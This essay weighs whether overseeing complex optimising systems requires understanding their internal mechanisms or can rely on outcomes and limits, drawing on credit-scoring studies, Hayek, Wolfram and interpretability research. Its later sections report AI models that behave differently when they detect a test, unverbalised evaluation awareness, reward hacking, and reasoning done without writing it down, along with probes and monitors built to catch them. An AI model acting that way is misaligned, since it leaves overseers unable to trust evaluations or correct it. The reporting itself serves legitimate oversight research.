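# Whether Governing a Highly Capable Optimising System Requires Understanding Its Causes, and the Case for Oversight by Outcomes

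## The question, and what causal transparency means

An optimising system selects its actions or outputs by how well they score on some objective. Examples include a program that sets prices to maximise revenue, a model trained to predict who will repay a loan, and an AI agent that plans its own steps towards a goal. Some people hold that we can govern a powerful system of this kind only if we can follow how it produces its effects. Others reply that the causes will be too intricate to follow, so it is more sensible to judge the system by its results and limit what it may do. The dispute contains two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether oversight without understanding can work. The second is whether such oversight, even with good results, can be legitimate, meaning a rightful exercise of power over the people affected.

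In consumer credit, lenders had settled by the 1990s on logistic regression, as *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) recounts. This formula gives each fact about the applicant a fixed weight, and a regulator could read the table of weights. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) built the newer kind of model, using about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They turned each file into 518 variables and used four fifths of the files to train boosted trees to predict default within two years. Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and their outputs add up to a predicted chance of repayment. On the files held back for testing, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome was 0.093, compared with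 0.110 for a linear formula with five variables. The larger model predicts better, but it has no table of weights to show a regulator.

The difficulty starts with how engineers make such models. They choose a general form, a set of past examples and a measure of error, rather than writing the rules themselves. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the error stops falling, and those numbers encode whatever rule results. The trained model may give a recent credit inquiry more weight when the applicant's balances are low, even though nobody at the lender decided that it should. Large language models are made in a similar way, with billions of numbers.

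What must the overseer of the credit model know? The overseer is the person or institution responsible for steering, checking and correcting a system. For an American bank, that includes the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced a supervisory letter of 2011, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the same guidance, describes the new approach as risk-based. But the question is more general than any guidance. The overseer may need only the model's record of who got credit and who repaid, or she may need to know how the model reaches each score.

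Blattner and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which a regulator who dislikes gaps in scores between ethnic groups sees only a five-variable summary of the lender's model, a straight-line formula fitted to its scores. The regulator dictates the five coefficients that the summary must show. The lender then subtracts the old straight-line part from its score, adds the required one, and leaves the rest of the model alone. Without this constraint, the lender's model approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. With a summary built on the five variables that best tracked repayment, the gap fell to 0.9 points. With the five that best tracked group membership, it fell almost to zero, and the error, at 0.103, was still lower than the simple formula's.

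This follows from a theorem. Let *f* be the score the lender would choose and *f\** the score the regulator would choose for the same population. The regulator does better with a complex model under a summary constraint than with a fully readable simple one if and only if a handful of variables describes the difference *f* − *f\** with less squared error than a handful describes *f\** itself. The regulator therefore only needs to understand how the two scores differ, provided that difference is simpler to describe than *f\**.

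So a regulator who could not follow the lender's model corrected a fault in it, at least in simulation. She still had to know what sort of fault to look for and what the five coefficients ought to be. The researchers worked out those values by training a second complex model to the regulator's own preferences on the same data. Whether she "understood" the lender's model depends on the meaning of the word, which people in this debate use in several senses.

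### The chain inside the model and the chain outside it

A system's mechanism is the chain of causes from its inputs to its decisions, or from its decisions to their effects. It matters which of the two chains is meant. An overseer has causal transparency when she can follow the mechanism well enough to say why an outcome occurred and what would have changed it.

A credit decision involves two causal chains. The first runs inside the model, from the applicant's file to the score and the refusal. The second runs from the refusal to its effects, which might include a loan from a worse lender, the loss of a loan the applicant would have repaid, or a district where fewer people can borrow. Someone can understand one chain well and know hardly anything about the other. For example, the owner of an old-fashioned scorecard could read every weight in it without learning how refusing a loan affects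 a household.

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) gives an example of how the outer chain can defeat a correction that looks sensible. Suppose a scoring system under-rates a minority group, and the lender responds by raising the group's scores. If creditworthy members of the group do not resemble creditworthy members of the majority, the extra credit may go to the wrong people, defaults may rise, and the group may end up worse off. Fuster and colleagues (2022), as summarised in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), modelled the whole mortgage market and found that machine learning expands credit overall but can also widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups. Inspecting the code would not reveal either effect.

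The world can also change while the model stays the same. In a second exercise, Blattner and colleagues added a stylised downturn by assuming that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently turned down would all repay in good times and all default in bad ones. In good times, the lender's model approved 53 per cent of the people who went on to default. In the downturn, the same unchanged model approved 65 per cent of those who defaulted.

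A lot of writing on transparency deals with the causal chain inside a system and then draws conclusions about control without arguing for the connection. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, describe how people treat seeing a system as the same as knowing how it works and being able to govern it. The step from seeing to knowing needs an argument, and so does the step from knowing to governing.

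### Why nobody can summarise the model

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons a regulator might get no useful answer about the credit model. The lender may be keeping the model secret, the people asking may lack the technical skill to read it, or its scale and way of working may make it too hard for even a skilled reader with full access to understand. In lending, all three can easily occur together. For example, the bank may call its variables a trade secret, the loan officer may never have studied statistics, and the engineer who trained the model may be unable to say in a sentence why it refused a particular applicant.

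The remedy depends on why a system is opaque. Chesterman points out in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* that a court can order a company to disclose a secret, and an expert can read a complicated program. Neither remedy helps with a system that is opaque by nature. Chesterman thinks the choice for such systems is between finding new forms of explanation, accepting that some decisions have no explanation, and keeping some decisions away from machines.

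Opacity is a lack of access to a mechanism, whether through secrecy, lack of skill or lack of tools, and in principle someone can remedy it. Incomprehensibility is worse, because human minds cannot follow the mechanism even with full access. Burrell's obstacle of scale can involve either. When a model's own makers don't understand it, it is rarely obvious whether they lack the right tools or the mechanism is beyond human understanding.

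Organisations also commonly plead complexity when the real obstacle is secrecy. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* discusses nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusals of such care more than doubled after the tool went live. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in five hundred appealed. The company could have published all these figures without explaining how the model worked.

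Kroll goes further and denies that any system is wholly inscrutable. The argument is roughly that when a lender uses a model it has built or bought, it judges the model adequate for some purpose, and so has reasons, good or bad, for that judgement. An outsider can demand those reasons and ask what the requirements were, who set them, which alternatives the designers rejected and how they tested the result. An outsider can also study what goes into the model, what comes out and what happens next. If none of this can be found, it is because somebody chose to work that way. Kroll would call deploying an inadequate system malpractice.

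Kroll's argument rebuts the lender who declines to account for a refusal. It does not make the decision trees easier to interpret, and Kroll grants that learned models are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism. Under this argument, the overseer examines the system's design and the justification for it, rather than how the model processed a particular file and produced a refusal. This will not satisfy someone who thinks governing requires knowing how the model produced that refusal.

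Another option is to use a readable model from the start, but credit studies disagree about how much accuracy this loses. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports discarding more than 80 per cent of the variables and training readable models on the rest with no loss of accuracy. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, did find a loss. On 20,000 applications to a lender in southern Europe, a readable model scored 0.734 and a neural network 0.792 on a measure of how reliably a model ranks defaulters as riskier than repayers, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The neural network also treated a disadvantaged group worse. The studies probably disagree partly because they define "readable" differently. Blattner and colleagues' comparison uses a linear model with five weights, which is much more restrictive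 than a pruned model that can still include nonlinear effects and interactions between variables.

### How much there is to know, and who has to know it

If a bank changes one entry in an application and the score rises, the bank has learned that the entry affects the score, but not how. Knowing that A causes B is different from knowing how A causes B, and both are different from knowing only that A and B are correlated.

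Kroll's example of clothing illustrates this. Suppose a credit model has picked up on how well applicants dress. It predicts well because good clothes go with income, and income goes with repayment. Changing an applicant's clothes would change the score without making the applicant more likely to repay. An overseer who varied the clothes and saw the score change would have established a true causal fact about the model. To foresee that applicants will start borrowing suits, she would also need to know something about how clothes, income and repayment are related.

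Most current technical explanations give knowledge-that about the inner chain. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, describes the main types. Some assign each input a share of the result, so that an applicant's age of 55 might account for 40 per cent of a refusal. Some approximate the complex model with a simpler one. Others give a counterfactual, such as that the bank would have approved the application if the applicant had been 50 or younger. All of these can be accurate even if nobody knows the path through the decision trees. Chesterman notes that regulators also license drugs on evidence that they work, without always knowing how. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far that precedent applies.

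In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel asks what a skilled person with full access to a system might still not know about how it works. She distinguishes three levels of this knowledge: the algorithm the system carries out, the code that implements the algorithm, and the particular run of that code on actual hardware and data.

For the credit model, knowing the algorithm means knowing the general rule by which files become scores. The lender's engineers know the training algorithm but not the rule that training produced. Knowing the code, in Creel's sense, means understanding how the parts work together to produce the result. Anyone can read a single tree, but a clerk could trace an application through every tree, arrive at the correct score, and still have no idea what the model rewards in general. Knowing the run means knowing what happened when this applicant's file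 was processed, such as whether the credit bureau had merged her record with that of someone with the same name.

Creel argues that an overseer can have any of these without the others, and that different faults show up at different levels. Cosmologists discovered coding errors in standard software by running the same model on two packages and comparing the results. Cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the algorithm would not reveal this. When Google researchers used an image classifier to generate pictures of the features it associated with dumbbells, the dumbbells had arms attached, apparently because the training photographs had so often included the lifter. An explanation can also clarify one level but not another. For example, a stand-in model may give a doctor a short, faithful list of the symptoms behind a diagnosis, although the original system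 never produces such a list.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote in 2004 that where scientists cannot eliminate opacity, they should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel replies that partial transparency is often available when full transparency is not, and that a good record is not enough. A good record does not explain anything, and much of science has no independent way to check a computed answer, so scientists have to catch errors in the process that produces it. Lending fits neither position neatly, because the bank eventually learns whether the applicants it approves repay, but usually never learns whether it was wrong to refuse the others.

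Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers sometimes use "opacity" for a property of an AI system and sometimes for the situation of the people trying to understand it. In the second sense, a mechanism is always transparent or opaque *to someone*, and the credit model has at least two relevant parties.

Explanations for overseers are easy to confuse with explanations for the people a decision affects. In November 2026 Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's new framework for AI in banks. Its director of AI, Evan LeFlore, asked how a bank can claim that its processes are credible if it cannot explain why a model denied someone credit, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). A bank examiner who asks this wants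 to know whether the bank has its model under control, whereas the applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down and what she can do about it. An answer that satisfies the examiner may be useless to her. Górski finds that applicants tend to get too little, such as a notice that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights that they cannot connect to their lives. Górski would add a legal justification for the decision, which goes beyond explaining how the model works.

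Cofone proposes grading disclosure by audience. The public would see approval and error rates, regulators would see detailed validation studies, and independent auditors would read the code under a duty of confidence. This may be the best practical arrangement, but it assumes that it is acceptable for most people to rely on experts to check a power they live under. Publicity is the requirement that those people be able to determine for themselves whether the power is exercised rightfully, and its defenders would want to dispute that assumption.

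### The two arguments

The argument that governing requires understanding is short.

1. To govern a system is, at the least, to be able to correct it when it goes wrong.
2. To correct a system, an overseer must be able to predict what an intervention will do.
3. To predict what an intervention will do, an overseer must know the system's mechanism.
4. Therefore an overseer can govern a system only if she has causal transparency.

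Suppose the regulator finds that the credit model treats one neighbourhood harshly and orders the lender to remove the postcode from its inputs. Several of the remaining variables may together predict the postcode, so the retrained model might produce nearly the same refusals as before. Someone who knew how the model combined its variables could have predicted this. The regulator, who did not, would have spent a year on an order that changed very little. Kroll's case of the raised credit scores presents the same problem for someone who understands the inside of the model but not what lies outside it.

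The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which can be read in more than one way. If "know the mechanism" includes knowing that a change in one place produces a change in another, then a programme of careful experiments might satisfy the premise. If it means knowing how the change produces its effect, at the level of the learned rule, then the lender in the example cannot satisfy it either, and nobody is governing the model now. Blattner and colleagues' regulator is a hard case for both readings, because she predicted the effect of her intervention from five coefficients and a model of her own. A defender of the premise can say that this was partial knowledge of the mechanism, but a critic can reply that if so little knowledge is enough, the premise requires hardly anything.

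The argument on the other side is longer, because it has to supply something in place of understanding.

1. The causal chains of a highly capable optimising system exceed what people can comprehend.
2. To insist on systems that people can comprehend is to forfeit much of the value of such systems.
3. Overseers can specify the outcomes they want, observe whether those outcomes occur, and attach sanctions to them, all without following the chain.
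4. Where outcomes would reveal a failure too late, institutional boundaries can hold it: limits on a system's mandate, permissions, resources or duration that apply whatever the system's reasoning.
5. Overseers owe the people governed nothing more than this.
6. Therefore overseers may and should govern such a system by outcomes and boundaries, without requiring causal transparency.

Premise 3 describes outcome-based oversight, which sets required results, measures them and attaches consequences, but leaves the means open. Process-based oversight sets or inspects how a system reaches its decisions. An outcome-based regulator of the credit model might set a maximum default rate and a maximum gap in approvals between groups, check both every quarter, and fine the bank if it exceeds either limit. Under premise 4, she might also cap the total the bank can lend based on the model alone, or make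 permission to use the model expire after a year. She would never need to examine the model's internal workings. She would, however, have to decide what to do when defaults jump in a recession, since, as Blattner and colleagues observe, it is hard to tell from bad results alone whether a bad choice or bad circumstances caused them.

The only direct conflict between the two arguments is between premise 3 of the first, that correction requires understanding the mechanism, and premises 3 and 4 of the second, that measurement, sanctions and limits are enough. The claim that the causal chains exceed comprehension is compatible with the argument for understanding. Together they imply that nobody can govern a highly capable optimising system, which many people would take as a reason not to build one. Premise 2 of the second argument describes what would be lost by not building it.

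Premise 5 concerns what people owe each other, while the previous four concern what people can comprehend, what they would lose and what they can control. It could be false even if the other four were true. The bank might keep defaults low and its approval gap closed, and stay within every limit, and an applicant could still fairly complain that it turned her away and nobody can tell her why. The argument for understanding, as stated, doesn't help her, because it requires only that the overseer can follow the mechanism. That requirement would be met even if the regulator understood the model completely and told her nothing.

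## Why the causal chains may be too intricate to follow

The argument for governing by outcomes starts from the premise that people cannot comprehend the causal chains of a highly capable optimising system. Supporting this premise requires a reason to think that better tools won't make those chains comprehensible. It isn't enough that nobody fully understands such systems today, since nobody knew in 1900 what genes were made of and biologists later found out. Several writers have offered such a reason, the earliest of them an economist who was thinking mainly about markets.

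### Patterns without particulars

In *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964), Friedrich Hayek measured the complexity of a pattern by the smallest number of elements needed to produce an instance of it. A planet circling a star takes two elements. The price of wheat takes many more, because it depends on what a great many farmers, millers and speculators know and expect, and none of them can represent the others.

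1. A particular event in a complex system, such as tomorrow's wheat price, depends on a very large number of particular facts and on how they bear on one another.
2. To explain or predict the event, an observer needs a correct theory and also the values of those facts.
3. No observer can collect them all.
4. So the observer can explain only the principle on which the system works, and predict only the general pattern of its behaviour.

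Hayek thought theory was still useful because it can rule things out. Darwin's theory cannot predict the next species, but it excludes many possibilities, such as a mare giving birth to a winged foal. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek argued that economists can measure only some of the facts that matter, and compared them to someone watching a ball game between well-matched teams. A spectator who knew the state of every player's muscles and attention at each moment could perhaps predict the score. Nobody can know all that, but anyone who knows the rules can say what will not happen.

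The argument applies poorly to a neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which uses adjustable weights to compute a number from the numbers it receives. Its engineers have every weight in a file and can record every intermediate number, so step 3 is false for a network. Scheall's *Lesser degrees of explanation* separates two obstacles in Hayek's work. The data problem is that we cannot hope to fill a model of a complex phenomenon with enough facts, and the theory problem concerns that model itself. Only the theory problem remains inside a network, but the data problem is as bad as Hayek thought on the path from a refused loan to the fortunes of a household or a district. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger when applied to a model's effects on the world than when people cite it to show that nobody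 can understand the inside of a model.

Another of Hayek's arguments does apply to a system's internal workings. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek reasoned that any apparatus for classifying things must be more complex than the things it classifies, so a human brain could never fully explain a human brain, let alone anything more intricate. This may be right about one mind working alone, but people working together can trace causes in systems that none of them fully understands. Manufacturers can trace an airliner crash to a faulty part, for example, even though no single engineer understands the whole aircraft.

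### No quicker way than running it

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, made the theory problem more precise with the idea of computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no calculation can predict its future state with substantially less work than the system itself does to reach it. Even someone who knows the rules and starting state of such a system exactly can find out what happens only by running it.

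The standard illustration is a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together by a fixed rule. In the rule Wolfram numbered 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of these two conditions holds: (a) its left neighbour is 1; (b) the cell itself or its right neighbour, or both, is 1. Here are the first steps of each, starting from a single 1 with zeros on both sides.

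```
               Rule 90                  Rule 30
step 0            1                        1
step 1          1 0 1                    1 1 1
step 2        1 0 0 0 1                1 1 0 0 1
step 3      1 0 1 0 1 0 1            1 1 0 1 1 1 1
step 4    1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1        1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
step 5  1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1    1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

At step 1 of Rule 30, for example, the middle cell and both its neighbours are 1. Both conditions therefore hold, so the middle cell becomes 0 at step 2.

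Rule 90, started from a single live cell, has a shortcut for counting the live cells in any row without working out the rows before it. The count is 2 raised to the number of ones in the step number's binary form. Step 5 is 101 in binary, which has two ones, so its row contains four live cells. One million has seven ones in binary, so the row at step one million contains 128.

Wolfram knew of no shortcut for computing the middle column of Rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether the work of computing the *n*th cell of that column must grow at least in proportion to *n*. So he called the rule irreducible largely because people had looked for a quicker way and not found one, which is evidence, but weaker than a proof that none exists.

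A system can be irreducible with respect to one question and easy to predict with respect to another. In Rule 30, for example, we can work out the first four cells of a distant row, counting from the left, without computing the rows before it. The first cell always has a 0 above it, a 0 above and to the left, and a 1 above and to the right, so it is always 1. The second is below the previous row's first cell, which is 1 and has a 0 to its left, so it is also 1. From step 2 onwards, the third cell is below a 1 with another 1 to its left, so it is 0. The fourth then has a 0 above it and a 1 above and to the left, which makes it the opposite of the previous row's fourth cell, so it is 0 on even steps and 1 on odd ones. The row at step 1,000,000 therefore begins 1, 1, 0, 0.

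Irreducibility limits prediction, whereas causal transparency is partly about explaining what has already happened. For example, the middle cell is 1 at step 5 because at step 4 it was already 1 and its left neighbour was 0. If it had been 0 at step 4, with its neighbours unchanged, it would be 0 at step 5. This is a complete causal explanation of one step, but the same kind of explanation for a million steps would be too long for anyone to read. Wolfram accepts that an observer can trace every step of such a process, and denies only that the trace will add up to a high-level explanation of why the process works.

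### From automata to neural networks

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, combines ideas from Hayek and Wolfram in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He was responding to a US Senate roadmap which suggested that the opacity of some AI systems might be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system operates. Ball argues that some orderly systems, such as markets and languages, arise from what people do without anyone having designed them. These systems come from a long search for whatever works, whether or not anyone can understand the result, so they tend to be computationally irreducible. Neural networks, he argues, arise in the same way, because training adjusts the weights until the errors shrink. He concludes that people will probably never have a perfect explanation of a neural network.

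Ball also argues, drawing on Wolfram's essay on machine learning, that there is a trade-off between how understandable a system is and how powerful it can be. If engineers forced training to produce only understandable solutions, they would cut it off from irreducible processes, and Wolfram thinks machine learning would then be unlikely to have the successes it has had.

Ball knows that the data missing in Hayek's case are available here, and treats this as further support. Ball argues that people can measure everything inside a network exactly and still cannot explain it, so the trouble must lie deeper than a shortage of facts. This is a fair reply on the data problem, but it does not establish irreducibility, because researchers would be in the same position if there were a theory that nobody had found yet. Running a network also takes little computation, so an overseer who wants to know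 what the credit model will do with a given file can feed it the file. But she can't feed it every file that anyone will ever submit, or observe in advance what its answers will lead to.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that a capable AI agent and its surroundings form one system, much as an animal and its habitat do. Ecologists are bad at predicting how habitats will respond to a changing climate or an invasive species. If the joint system of agent and surroundings is irreducible, inspecting the agent's internal data gives no shortcut, and the most efficient way to learn what the agent will do in an environment is to run it there. The essay cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. Almost a thousand neuroscientists protested against this $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the neurons up within about a year of its start.

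The obvious objection is that a system with irreducible detail can still follow reliable laws at a higher level, and the overseer may need only those laws. Nobody can follow the molecules in a canister of gas, but an engineer who knows the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas can calculate the pressure and say whether the canister will burst.

The gas law works because the molecules are interchangeable and their differences average out, so the comparison is less reassuring for systems whose parts are not like that. Hayek had made a related point about statistics, which handles large numbers by treating the items it counts as though they had no systematic connections with one another. In a market or an organism, those connections largely determine how the whole behaves. *The limited upside of interpretability* quotes ecologists who place most ecosystems in a middle range, with too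 many parts to follow and too much local interaction to average away. A trained network probably belongs there too. Researchers do have something like a gas law for language models, since average error in predicting text falls smoothly as engineers add data and computing power. But nobody can work out from that curve whether a particular model will lie to a customer.

The essay concludes that coarse models can make robust predictions of limited scope, and that safety plans should rest on simple measures such as restricting what an agent can do. A commenter named Erik replied that looking inside the system might be how to get those coarse predictions. Nobody can foresee the individual moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without running it, yet anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Suppose researchers found that an AI system was internally checking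 whether it was still in a test environment, and that it behaved quite differently when they altered the result of the check. That would be a small but very useful discovery about the mechanism. Erik called this picture unrealistically optimistic, but could not see how irreducibility ruled it out. Irreducibility does not rule it out, for the same reason that it does not prevent us from predicting the left edge of Rule 30.

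### Terabytes and paragraphs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the science writer Laura Hiscott base their argument on size rather than irreducibility. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) criticises mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network by finding which neurons and connected groups of neurons carry out a task.

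1. An advanced model's abilities reside in its weights, a file of terabytes.
2. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte.
3. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something vastly smaller. They can't, so it doesn't.
4. A short explanation must therefore leave something out, and what it leaves out will be the rare and awkward cases that no simple rule covers.
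5. Those are the cases in which risks tend to arise.

A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, so better writing will not close the gap in step 2. Step 4 makes the argument relevant to oversight. The regulator in Blattner and colleagues' simulation, who saw only a five-variable summary of the credit model, could correct an average difference between groups, but she could not have worked out from the summary's five coefficients how the model treats an applicant with a very unusual file.

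Step 3 is less secure because it assumes that explaining a system means supplying a working substitute for it. A telephone directory can't be compressed to a paragraph either, but people can understand it because they look up one entry at a time. An overseer usually has a particular question, such as whether a model uses the applicant's postcode or behaves differently when it detects a test. The answer may be a single word however large the model file is, although finding it may take an enormous amount of work.

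The comparison with a directory understates the difficulty, since a directory's entries don't affect each other. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe AI models as systems with countless weak connections between huge numbers of parts, where studying one component alone may be misleading. They report that a DeepMind team spent months in 2023 finding a group of components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that seemed to handle one specific task. When the researchers slightly changed the task's format, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved. In work published in 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that appeared to respond to one clear type of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when they tried another set of texts. An overseer who relied on either result would have had a partly wrong answer to her particular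 question.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still think the inside of a model can be studied. They recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do. Researchers would look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explanation that starts from the smallest parts, so someone could accept their whole argument and still hold that overseers should look inside the model.

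Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the broadest claim. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls an AI system unexplainable if, for some of its decisions, no explanation is both wholly accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand a wholly accurate explanation of some of its decisions. He argues that if a network weighs thousands of factors, a full list of them with their weights is accurate but too long for anyone to take in, while a list of the three that mattered most is easy to follow but no longer accurate. He expects the problem to grow as the gap in intelligence between machines and people widens.

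Those definitions make the conclusion hard to dispute, but they demand more than anyone asks of other explanations. Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, points out that a wholly accurate account of a coin's fall from the Leaning Tower of Pisa would have to include the air stirred by nearby pigeons and the pull of distant stars. We accept explanations without such details because an explanation need only be accurate enough for its task. Weinberger has little enthusiasm for explanation, and thinks machine learning often works because it captures the world's own complexity. Sufficient accuracy for the task is still the right standard for an overseer. She has to establish whether the omitted details could change her decision, and with rare, severe failures they might.

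### Where a simple model would do

All these arguments take the complicated model as given. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, questions the need for it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues against attaching a simplified explanation to an opaque model. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model and so make it unnecessary. Any less faithful explanation is wrong about some cases, and its user can't tell which ones.

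Rudin proposes training a readable model instead, arguing that people exaggerate the loss of accuracy. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and may draw on more than 130 facts. Rudin and colleagues used records from Florida to train a model that consists of three rules. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on those data.

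Such results are to be expected when many quite different models fit the data almost equally well, because a large and varied set of good models probably includes one that people can read. This tends to happen with tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or number of arrests, and where chance limits how well anyone could predict. Credit files are tables like this, although the credit studies disagree about how much less accurate readable models are.

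It holds much less well when the inputs are pixels or words. One pixel means nothing by itself, and most of a model's work is building concepts from millions of them. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so readable models are possible even for images. But no list of rules writes working software or holds a conversation. Rudin's argument shows that the incomprehensibility premise is false of many systems that people call black boxes, quite possibly including the credit model, but it does not refute the premise for the highly capable systems whose governance is most in dispute.

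### How much researchers can now read

For those systems the evidence comes from interpretability, the research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, bet strongly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that within five to ten years researchers would have a kind of brain scan for AI, likely to reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

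Much of this optimism rested on sparse autoencoders. Early researchers had found some neurons that responded to a single recognisable thing, such as a wheel, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to an incoherent mixture. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers then look at which texts activate each item and often find a recognisable concept, which they call a feature.

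With this method Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more concepts, in which case the features found would be 3 per cent of the total or less. Researchers could also trace some circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another. When someone asks the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". Amodei estimated that a model contains millions of such circuits, and that researchers had found only a small number of them by hand.

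The method then disappointed some of its users. Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, as Hendrycks and Hiscott report. By December the company's interpretability researchers had announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. Others kept using sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes from June, still calls them valuable.

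In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons seemed unreadable, and that most individual neurons are readable after all. The team split each neuron into two halves, its positive and its negative activity, and counted them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, they estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs, leaving 2 to 4 per cent that nobody yet understands. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

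Cammarata argues that much of what had looked like an arbitrary mixture is left over from how neurons develop during training. One neuron began by detecting the sequence "iy", went on to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", in which "iy" never occurs. The combination would baffle anyone who had not watched the neuron during training. A cleaner test used InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer easy to interpret.

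Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the title of The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* shows that not everyone accepts it. The 90 per cent figure depends on how strictly one defines "one job" and how much weak activity one counts. In November, however, Anthropic researchers reported a compatible result, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If both findings hold, they remove one reason for thinking networks unreadable, but they do not answer the argument from size. A reader who knows every word in a statute may still not know what the statute does, and a network has millions of neurons that act on one another.

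Other researchers have made progress with a more modest goal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in plain prose, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must carry. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used the method to find cases of evaluation awareness, in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even interpretable. A description might carry the information and still mislead a human reader, so the researchers checked their findings by independent methods.

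A probe is an even narrower tool, a small detector trained to pick up one signal in a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear signal accompanies reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating) and that probes can detect the hacking as it happens. Someone can use such a probe without any general account of how the model works, just as a driver can use an oil-pressure light.

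Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed course. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and tools that translate internal activity into text have been more tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team changed its priorities partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers learn less from what they write.

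### Not understood, or not understandable

These changes of plan are evidence that full understanding is far off, but they don't show that those who called it hopeless were right. Lindsey gives the needs of present-day safety work as a reason for the shift, and a team may turn to more urgent work even if the original task is possible.

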